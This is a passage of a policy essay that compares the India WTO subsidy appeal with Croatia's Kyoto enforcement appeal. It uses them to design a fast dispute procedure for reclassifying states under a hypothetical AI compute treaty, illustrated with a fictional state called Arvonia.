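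The panel placed the burden of proof on the United States, the complaining state. It held that a state must raise an exemption itself, but that the complaining state must then prove the exemption doesn't apply. Under the DMA, by contrast, the company has to prove its rebuttal. The burden of proof made little difference in this case because the two sides agreed on the figures and disagreed only about the law.

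### An appeal that nobody could hear

A WTO panel told India to withdraw export subsidies within 90 to 180 days, depending on the scheme, according to Reuters' *WTO panel rules India export subsidies illegal, upholds US case* (2019). As JD Supra explains, this period starts only when the WTO adopts the panel's report.

Under its reverse voting rule, the WTO adopts a report unless every member present, including the state that won, agrees to reject it. The losing state therefore can't block adoption alone, but it can appeal, and members may not consider the report until the appeal is over. Like the EU's rule on budget fines, the WTO's rule applies only if the case gets past an earlier step.

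India appealed on 19 November 2019, according to antidumping.vn's *India files appeal against WTO panel report on export subsidies*. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, has at most 60 days to decide a case about banned subsidies. But three of its seven members must hear each appeal, and the United States had been blocking new appointments, which require consensus. Three weeks after India appealed, the Appellate Body had too few members to take new cases.

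The ban on export subsidies still applied to India, because it comes from the agreement, not the panel. But without an adopted report, the United States could not ask the WTO to authorise retaliation, which is the usual penalty for ignoring a ruling.

India and the United States settled the dispute in June 2023, 43 months after the appeal. During a visit by India's prime minister to Washington, they agreed to terminate six WTO disputes, and India agreed to remove retaliatory tariffs on American almonds, apples and other goods (USTR, *United States Announces Major Resolution on Key Trade Issues with India*, 2023). They notified the WTO in July (Economic Times, *India, US inform WTO of mutual resolution of all six disputes*, 2023).

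By then, about six of the eight years India had claimed were over, so it got most of the time it wanted without facing an enforceable ruling, even though it lost the argument. The terms of the deal don't show how much the appeal was worth to India, because they also cover five other disputes.

### Why the problem persists

The Appellate Body still could not hear appeals in September 2026, and ministers had failed to agree on a WTO reform plan in March, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). On 24 February the United States blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the body's vacancies, for the 95th time. It also appealed to the empty body against a ruling on its own clean energy tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*,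 describes this as sending the ruling into "a legal void". A state can therefore block appointments to an appeal body and then avoid a ruling by appealing to it.

Some WTO members have set up a substitute appeal process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arrangement. They agree in advance to send appeals between them to arbitrators, using an existing provision of the WTO's dispute rules. The first case concerned Colombia's duties on frozen fries from the EU, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

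The arrangement binds only members that join. It began in 2020, after India's appeal, and neither India nor the United States had joined by the time they settled. A state that expects to lose cases and wants to delay them has the least reason to join, so a voluntary substitute is least likely to cover the states a treaty most needs to bind.

### Croatia's missing emissions

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised states from 2008 to 2012. It calculated each state's allowance from its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Croatia had to keep its emissions 5% below that level, so its allowance for the five years was

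**A = 5 × 0.95 × E**

where E is its base-year emissions.

Emissions from Croatia's own territory were low in 1990, when it was still part of Yugoslavia. It had invested in coal plants in other Yugoslav republics, and only 27% of the electricity it used came from fossil-fuel plants at home, according to the UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010). (The UNFCCC is the UN's climate convention, the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol.) In 2006 the convention's members allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions figure.

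Croatia used the higher figure to calculate its Kyoto allowance. This made the allowance 16.6 million tonnes (5 × 0.95 × 3.5), or about 11%, larger than the 148.8 million tonnes that expert reviewers had calculated. The reviewers objected because the 2006 decision concerned Croatia's commitments under the convention, not the Protocol.

In its 2009 written submission, Croatia said it expected its emissions to exceed the lower allowance by 21 to 25 million tonnes. The Kyoto Protocol penalised each excess tonne by deducting 1.3 tonnes from the state's next allowance. Croatia put its total deduction at about 30 million tonnes, nearly a full year of its emissions.

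### A decision in thirteen weeks

The dispute went to the Enforcement Branch, a panel of ten people with legal experience. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol elected them, but they did not represent their governments. The UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) reproduces decision 27/CMP.1, which sets out the panel's procedure. A faster version of that procedure applied to disputes about whether a state was eligible to trade emission allowances.

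| Step | Ordinary time limit | Expedited time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Branch checks whether the question deserves examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| State makes its first written submission | 10 weeks after notification | 4 weeks after notification |
| Branch adopts a preliminary finding | 4 weeks after the submission or hearing | 6 weeks after notification, or 2 weeks after a hearing if that is sooner |
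| State answers the finding | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Branch adopts a final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | About 35 weeks with a hearing | About 14 weeks |

If a state didn't answer the preliminary finding in time, the branch had to confirm that finding immediately. The branch could extend the ordinary time limits only when the circumstances of a case justified it.

The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* dates the reviewers' report to 28 August 2009. The branch adopted its preliminary finding on 13 October, heard Croatia in November and decided against it on 26 November, 13 weeks after the report. The WTO panel ruled on India's subsidies about 17 months after it was established, though it also had to examine five complicated schemes.

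The branch relied on the Protocol's text, which let states in transition to a market economy use a different base year but did not provide for adding emissions to the 1990 total. It also held that the members of the convention and the members of the Protocol decide separately, even if they are mostly the same states, so a decision under one treaty does not automatically apply under the other.

Like India, Croatia argued that a literal reading defeated the treaty's purpose and treated it unfairly. It said other states had received similar flexibility. Four of them were poor comparisons because the Protocol expressly accepted their base years. Slovenia was a better one because it had also been part of Yugoslavia and got a different base year through a later decision under the convention. The branch replied that Slovenia's case was not before it and that equal treatment in the review process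 was outside its mandate. This may be correct, but the branch did not answer Croatia's strongest argument.

The branch declared Croatia non-compliant, required it to submit a plan to correct its allowance and suspended it from Kyoto's carbon trading system.

### The appeal rules

Decision 27/CMP.1 allows a state to appeal only against a decision "relating to" its emission target, and only if it believes it was denied due process. The state has 45 days to appeal to the annual meeting of all Kyoto members, and the enforcement branch's decision stands while the appeal is pending. Overriding the branch requires three quarters of the members voting, so if 160 states had voted, Croatia would have needed 120. If Croatia had won, the case would have gone back to the branch for a new decision.

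Croatia appealed on 14 January 2010, 44 days after it was notified. It claimed a denial of due process, but most of its arguments concerned how to interpret the treaty.

The members discussed the appeal, the first they had received, at the end of 2010 but did not finish. They asked the UN climate secretariat to explain the rules. The resulting paper, the UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011), points out that the rules required the members to "consider" an appeal at their next meeting, but not to decide it.

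The paper also questions whether Croatia could appeal at all. Under a narrow reading, a decision "relating to" the emission target is one about whether a state met its target, which the branch could not judge until about 2015. Under a broader reading, Croatia could appeal because its suspension from trading affected its ability to meet the target.

According to the paper, the members could not review the substance of the branch's decision. This limit was meant to keep a political body from deciding whether a state had complied. But the paper suggests that due process may include consistency between decisions, which might have let Croatia raise its comparison with Slovenia.

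The paper came out in September 2011, too late to help Croatia, which had withdrawn its appeal in August. The letter in the UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) gives no reason. In December, Croatia accepted the reviewers' figure. The branch restored Croatia's trading rights on 8 February 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012). The suspension had lasted more than 26 months.

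### When the appeal body does not act

| | WTO: India | Kyoto: Croatia |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for appeal | Any question of law in the panel's report | Denial of due process, in decisions relating to the emission target |
| Who decides | Three members of the Appellate Body | All Kyoto members, with a three-quarters majority to override |
| Time limit for a decision | 60 days | None; the members must consider the appeal at their next yearly meeting |
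| Status of the ruling meanwhile | No effect until the appeal ends | In force |
| If the appeal body does nothing | The ruling stays blocked | The ruling stays in force |
| How the dispute ended | A wider trade deal after 43 months | Croatia withdrew its appeal after almost 19 months |

Neither appeal body reached a decision, so the outcome depended largely on whether the original ruling applied while the appeal was pending. The WTO's 60-day limit is much stricter than anything in Kyoto's appeal rules, but missing it had no consequence, as with the Council's deadlines in 2003. In the earlier model of when a challenge is worthwhile, a WTO appeal suspends the ruling indefinitely, while a Kyoto appeal doesn't suspend it at all.

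The interim rule also determined which party needed a decision. The United States wanted its ruling to take effect, but India could wait. Under Kyoto, Croatia went without trading rights for each month the dispute continued. It could regain them by accepting the reviewers' figure, and when it did, the enforcement branch restored them within six weeks.

Kyoto's rule that a ruling stays in force during an appeal has a serious drawback, however. If the branch had treated Croatia unfairly, Croatia would have had no remedy while the members postponed their decision from one yearly meeting to the next. Even if they had voted, Croatia would have been unlikely to win the required three-quarters majority. The rule is easier to defend if the appeal body can correct mistakes quickly, which Kyoto's could not do.

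The penalties differed too. The Enforcement Branch could itself suspend Croatia from Kyoto's trading system, whereas a WTO ruling works only if the losing state changes its laws or the winner is prepared to retaliate. Even an adopted report might not have changed India's policies quickly, so the interim rule doesn't explain the whole difference between the cases.

### How far two cases can go

Croatia had other reasons to give in. Its government decided to withdraw the appeal in June 2011, while it was completing negotiations to join the EU, and a dispute over climate obligations was probably unwelcome. Croatia was also a small state, and a larger one might have ignored the suspension or persuaded the other members to change the rules.

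Both disputes were about what a treaty meant. India accepted its GNP figures, and Croatia did not claim that the reviewers had mismeasured the emissions on its territory. The cases are therefore of little help in predicting how legal bodies would handle a state that disputes the measurement itself, especially if the evidence is secret.

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol shows a further limit, because it took effect before the Enforcement Branch could judge whether Canada had met its target. Canada's emissions were far above that target when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The penalty, a deduction of 1.3 tonnes from the next allowance for each excess tonne, had no force against Canada because it would have no next allowance.

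Canada had no appeal pending, so its withdrawal is not evidence that strict interim rules drive states away. But a rule that keeps obligations in force during an appeal works only if the state stays in the treaty. India's open-ended appeal weakened the WTO's ruling, yet India remained a member and eventually settled. Immediate penalties might have made India comply sooner, but a state with more to lose and less to gain from membership might have left.

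## A dispute procedure for reclassifying states under an AI treaty

No AI treaty yet moves states between tiers according to their computing power. Researchers have published drafts and proposals with compute thresholds, but these contain little about how a state could dispute the result of crossing one.

### What the drafts and proposals contain

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. These thresholds apply to training runs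 and clusters, whereas a tiered treaty would classify whole states.

The draft also requires the parties to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence, and it includes no way to disprove this. A developer can get an exemption in advance for activities such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but the United States and China, the initial members of the draft's Executive Council, can each veto it.

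The head of the draft's technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any member can again veto approval. An online draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes changes easier, since its Article XIV requires only a Council majority for new technical definitions.

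The MIRI draft sets deadlines only for the first stage of a dispute. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can go to the Executive Council, but the draft sets no time limit or standard of proof for the Council's decision and provides no body to hear appeals. The Council also decides by consensus, so it probably couldn't find the United States or China in breach unless that country agreed.

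Meanwhile, a state with credible evidence of dangerous AI development may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting. That seems optimistic, because nothing obliges the Council to issue a ruling.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a milder proposal, enforced through trade. An international organisation would certify whether states regulate AI properly. Participating states would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting AI chips to them. Losing certification could therefore be very expensive, but the paper's account of how certification works includes no appeal.

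Newer work focuses on other problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and mentions that an agreement needs dispute resolution, but it examines only the technical side of verification and enforcement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) covers when states should relax a compute limit and how they might withdraw. A procedure for contesting reclassification therefore has to borrow mostly from the DMA, the Kyoto Protocol and similar regimes.

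### A state with a large weather service

Suppose a treaty puts every state with computing power equal to at least 20,000 H100s in its upper tier. States in the lower tier only have to report their total computing power every three months. Those in the upper tier must also license large training runs, admit foreign inspectors to their data centres and disclose plans for new ones. The treaty presumes that a state in the upper tier could develop dangerous AI models.

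Arvonia, a fictional member, has the equivalent of 22,000 H100s, of which 6,000 belong to its weather service. Its government argues that forecasting the weather has nothing to do with dangerous AI. Without those 6,000 chips, Arvonia would have 16,000 and stay in the lower tier.

### What a state may argue

Arvonia should be able to dispute the count or the presumed conclusion, but not the threshold of 20,000, which it accepted when it joined.

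This is less simple if a treaty body can change the threshold later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. To keep pace, the treaty body would have to lower the threshold from 20,000 to about 6,700 after one year, and many states would enter the upper tier without buying any new chips. A state should then be able to argue that the body exceeded its powers or skipped a required step, but not to dispute the new threshold itself, because that would reopen the negotiations after every adjustment.

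The treaty could also exclude arguments about economic hardship and about how other states were treated, which would keep disputes short. But this would rule out even good comparisons, like Croatia's with Slovenia. Requiring the decision-maker to publish its reasons and explain any departure from its earlier decisions would partly address this problem.

The hardest question is whether the presumption concerns what a state does with its chips or what it could do with them. Arvonia's weather computers could switch to AI training. At 40% of their peak speed, 6,000 H100s would complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 49 days. Arvonia's use of them for forecasting is irrelevant if only capability matters. But a test based only on current use would let a state keep its chips busy with harmless work until it wanted them for something else.

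A conditional exemption avoids both problems. Arvonia would stay in the lower tier as long as the weather service accepts monitoring and continues to do mainly weather forecasting. Scher and colleagues partly take this approach. Their draft covers "every supercomputer" but allows different kinds of monitoring depending on how likely a cluster is to run AI.

### Burden and standard of proof

It is fairer to split the burden of proof, with the treaty's secretariat proving the count and the state proving its rebuttal, than to put it all on the state. A state knows its own computers far better than any outsider does, which is a reason to make it prove everything, but the secretariat could then reclassify it on a guess.

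Proving the count could be difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing compute rules rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified facilities housing only 15% of them. Satellites reliably find only data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, so they could miss Arvonia's weather cluster.

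If the secretariat had to prove an exact figure, a state could win by declaring nothing. The secretariat should only have to show that the state is more likely than not above the threshold, and it should be free to use the best information it has if the state withholds records. If a state can't separate its AI work from the rest, everything would count under the rule from the Zalando case. This is less harsh for Arvonia than it sounds, because Arvonia doesn't need to know the exact division. It crosses the threshold only if at least 4,000 of the weather service's 6,000 chips count.

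How convincing the rebuttal must be depends on which mistake is worse, and the earlier formula for suspending duties can be adapted to this question. Let q be the probability that the state belongs in the lower tier, H the harm of wrongly moving it up, and D the harm of wrongly leaving it down. The panel should accept the rebuttal if

**q > D / (H + D)**

If wrongly leaving a state in the lower tier is three times as harmful as wrongly moving it up, the state should have to show a 75% probability that it belongs there. Nobody can measure H and D precisely, but the formula still implies that an exemption conditional on monitoring should require less proof than an unconditional one, because monitoring reduces D by exposing mistakes sooner. The ByteDance standard of a "high degree of plausibility" might suit a conditional exemption, but an unconditional one should require something closer to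 certainty.

### Evidence and deadlines

The treaty should require the state to submit all its evidence at the start, but let it add to that evidence once, in reply to a preliminary finding from the secretariat. This step would take about a week and spare the state from guessing the objections in advance, as ByteDance had to.

Two weeks should be enough for the first submission, because Arvonia reports its computing power every three months and would usually know in advance that it was approaching the threshold. The MIRI draft allows five days, which may be enough to explain a suspicious building but is hardly enough to assemble and check months of computer logs.

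### Who decides

| Decision-maker | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Council of member states | Its members have the power to enforce the result | Large states and their allies can block decisions |
| Technical secretariat | Fast and expert | It would be judging its own count |
| Independent panel | Members don't represent governments | States must agree on how to appoint them |
| International court | Strong legal authority | Slow, and states may not accept its jurisdiction |

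An independent panel of technical and legal experts seems best, since it resembles the body that decided Croatia's case in 13 weeks. Its weak point is that a state could block appointments, as the United States did when it disabled the WTO's Appellate Body. The AI treaty should prevent this. States could agree on a long list of experts when they join and draw five by lot for each dispute. Experts would stay on the list until they were replaced.

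Member states may still want some control over the panel. Reverse voting gives them that without letting a few of them obstruct it.

### Reverse voting in two treaties

Before the WTO began work in 1995, its predecessor adopted a panel's report on a trade dispute only by consensus, so the losing state could block it. The WTO instead requires a consensus to reject a report, so adoption is almost automatic unless the losing state appeals first, as India did.

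The Chemical Weapons Convention uses reverse voting for "challenge inspections", which any member state can demand at a suspected site in another member state. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. They can stop it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state facing it may take part in the decision.

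The Council has 41 members, so a state that wants to avoid an inspection needs 31 governments to vote to stop it within half a day. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead. If inspections instead needed approval under the Council's usual two-thirds rule, approval would take 28 votes, and 14 members could prevent it by voting no or staying away.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so this rule has not really been tested. States may have thought that a request would seem too hostile, or that an inspection would find too little. A strong voting rule doesn't help if no state is willing to start the procedure, which is a reason to have the secretariat start reclassification automatically.

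Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Convention's but leave out the reverse vote. Their Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites.

The panel's decision on reclassification would stand unless three quarters of a council voted to reject it within a week, with the states involved in the dispute not voting. Requiring three quarters is probably better than requiring unanimity, as the WTO does, because states could then correct an absurd decision, which the WTO's rule practically never allows.

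The same principle should apply if the panel misses its deadline. Reclassification would then take effect, so a state could not gain by obstructing the panel. However, a state with a good case would also have to comply until the panel ruled.

### Duties during the dispute

It makes sense to treat each duty separately, as with Amazon's advertising repository, so that Arvonia gains little from delay but keeps its secrets until the panel rules.

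| Duty | When it starts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep complete logs of large computing jobs | With the notice | Cheap, and reveals nothing by itself |
| Seal power and network meters at the disputed site | With the notice | Preserves evidence, which only the panel can open |
| No unlicensed training run above 10^25 FLOP | With the notice | Arvonia can train the model later, but can't undo its release |
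| Admit inspectors to all data centres | After the panel's decision | Inspectors can't forget what they have seen |
| Disclose plans for new data centres | After the panel's decision | Others can't forget the plans either |

The ban on large training runs matters most, since the weather service's chips alone could finish such a run within ten weeks. If Arvonia is in the right, the ban sets it back several weeks in a competitive field. But the delay is the same whether or not the dispute is sincere, and it gives Arvonia a reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

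### Appeals, repeat challenges and rivals

The WTO allows appeals on questions of law, and the Kyoto Protocol allows them over due process. Neither would clearly help a state whose computers the panel had miscounted. An AI treaty could allow an appeal if the panel denied a fair hearing, exceeded its powers or made an obvious factual error that changed the result. Three other experts from the list would have two weeks to rule on the appeal. The panel's decision would apply until they ruled, and would stand if they missed the deadline.

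A state that loses a dispute should be able to bring a new challenge when the facts change. The AI Act's six-month wait for some reassessments is a reasonable model, although a state that has scrapped half its chips shouldn't have to wait that long. A state could also abuse the process by dropping just below the threshold for each report and then buying more chips. To prevent this, the treaty could require a state to stay below 90% of the threshold in two consecutive reports before it returns to the lower tier.

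Other states should be able to contest a successful rebuttal. Opera could challenge the decision not to designate Edge, and Arvonia's neighbours would have a stronger interest than Opera did if they thought the weather service was a cover for military AI. Without their evidence, the panel would hear mainly from Arvonia and the secretariat. Rival states might use appeals to harass each other, so the treaty could make all objecting states share one appeal, on the same grounds and with the same two-week limit. The sealed meters would stay in place until the appeal ended.

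### An illustrative timetable

The dates below are invented, and they show how Arvonia's case might run if everyone met the deadlines.

| Day | Date | Step | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March 2030 | The secretariat sends Arvonia its count of 22,000 and the supporting evidence; the first three duties in the previous table begin | |
| 14 | 15 March | Arvonia files its rebuttal with all its evidence | Reclassification takes effect |
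| 28 | 29 March | The secretariat finishes its inspection of the weather service and sends a preliminary finding; other states get a summary | The case goes to the panel without a finding |
| 35 | 5 April | Arvonia replies, and other states comment | The panel uses the evidence it has |
| 49 | 19 April | The panel decides | Reclassification takes effect |
| 56 | 26 April | Last day for the council to reject the decision, or for a state to appeal | The decision stands |
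| 70 | 10 May | The appeal experts rule | The decision stands |

Arvonia's rebuttal includes its forecasting schedule, purchase contracts and ten weeks of computer logs. Conventional weather models solve physics equations, usually with numbers stored in 32 or 64 bits, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Inspectors can therefore often tell the two apart from how the chips operate, without seeing the forecasts. They can also rerun some of the logged jobs to check that the logs are accurate.

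Inspectors don't have to check everything. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take up about 70% of the weather service's computing time over ten weeks. If the inspectors checked five random samples, the chance of missing it would be about 0.3^5, or 0.2%. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only 7%, so they would need more samples, but with 50 the chance of missing it would be about 0.93^50, or 3%. These figures assume inspectors recognise AI training when they see it, which a state could try to prevent by disguising its jobs.

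Inspectors find that the weather service also trains AI models to predict storms, using about 1,500 of its chips. In its preliminary finding, the secretariat counts all 6,000 because the service could expand this work. Arvonia replies with its budget for the next two years and offers to let the secretariat limit the network speed between most of the chips, which would make large-scale training impractical.

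The panel counts the 1,500 chips, bringing Arvonia's total to 17,500, and grants a conditional exemption. A neighbouring state appeals, arguing that the panel ignored the chips' capability. The appeal experts reject this argument because the network limit addresses capability. The sealed meters become permanent, and Arvonia stays in the lower tier. If Arvonia had refused to show its logs, all 22,000 chips would have counted and it would have moved up on 19 April.

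Ten weeks is short, even compared with Croatia's case, which was mainly about the meaning of a treaty. But at the current rate, the best models' time horizon grows by more than half in that time, so a longer procedure would rely more on the temporary duties.

### Would powerful states leave?

A powerful state that expects to lose a dispute may withdraw from the treaty. Finke assumes that states have no technical means of shutting down each other's AI development, and concludes that a great power's main reason to comply would be its reputation. Trager and colleagues warn that if one key state leaves, others could follow.

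A notice period can make it harder for a state to escape a ruling by withdrawing. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke recommends only four months, partly because a state outside the treaty could build a large data centre in about that time and the members would need to respond. Both periods are longer than the ten-week procedure, so a state that gave notice on the first day would still be a member when the appeal ended.

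But a notice period is only a legal obligation, and a state willing to break the treaty can ignore it. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The usual alternative is to give powerful states a veto, as the MIRI draft does, which makes it easier for them to stay but also lets them block rulings against themselves. A fair and quick hearing gives a state more reason to stay than a slow or biased one, but it probably wouldn't keep the United States or China in the treaty if either thought its security was at stake. Most frontier AI development takes place in those two countries. This is the most serious of the objections, and no dispute procedure can fully answer it.

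### When the decisive evidence is secret

Arvonia might run military calculations on its weather computers. Its accusers might know about a hidden data centre only through a spy. In both cases, somebody refuses to show the evidence that would settle the dispute.

Inspectors can often protect a state's own secrets by looking at less. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers during an inspection. Logging off would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, but inspectors can use power and network traffic meters to learn something about how chips are working without seeing the data on them. Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. If a state refuses even these checks, its chips should count. Otherwise, any state with a military could rebut a designation by claiming secrecy.

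An accuser's secrets need different treatment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, began considering material from national intelligence services after the discovery of secret facilities in Iraq. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and kept its own ability to check the material. Some states briefed its director general privately.

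A dispute panel could use intelligence in the same way, as a reason to send inspectors to a particular building. It should not reclassify a state on secret evidence alone, because the state couldn't answer the evidence and its rivals would have an incentive to exaggerate. The state should at least learn the substance of the claim, such as the location and estimated number of chips. Some true accusations would fail under this rule because the accuser would not reveal even that much.

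### Would a fast panel make too many mistakes?

A panel that decides in seven weeks will make more mistakes than a court that takes two years. But a slow decision also harms a wrongly reclassified state, which has to comply while it waits.

Suppose the fast procedure takes 2.3 months, including the appeal, and wrongly rejects one good rebuttal in five. A state that is wrongly rejected waits six months, tries again and wins. On average, a state with a good rebuttal spends 2.3 + 0.2 × (6 + 2.3) ≈ 4 months under duties it should not have. A court that never makes a mistake but takes 26 months would keep it under those duties more than six times as long. The fast procedure would still be better for innocent states if it rejected half of their rebuttals, as long as the second attempt succeeded.

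The comparison is weaker for duties that cannot be undone, such as letting foreign inspectors into a secret laboratory. The panel could postpone an inspection until the appeal ends if the state shows that the visit would reveal a specific secret. A fast decision could also exempt a state wrongly, but a conditional exemption keeps the meters running, and other states can appeal.

### States without a court above them

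The EU can make a gatekeeper such as ByteDance comply because companies operate under its laws and courts. The same rules may have little effect on a state such as Arvonia, which has an army, a seat in the treaty's own institutions and no court above it that can seize its property.

However, states respond to classifications even without a court if other states attach consequences to them. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they add that its effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

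They suggest requiring each member to write the trade restrictions into its own law as a condition of certification. Restrictions would then apply automatically to a state that loses its certificate, unless governments acted together to prevent them. This applies the idea behind reverse voting to enforcement. If Arvonia lost its case and refused to comply, other members would stop selling it AI chips without first agreeing on a punishment.

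This works best against a state that has to import its chips, as most do. It would be much weaker against a state that makes its own or controls part of the supply chain, because its trading partners might suffer more from the restrictions than it would.
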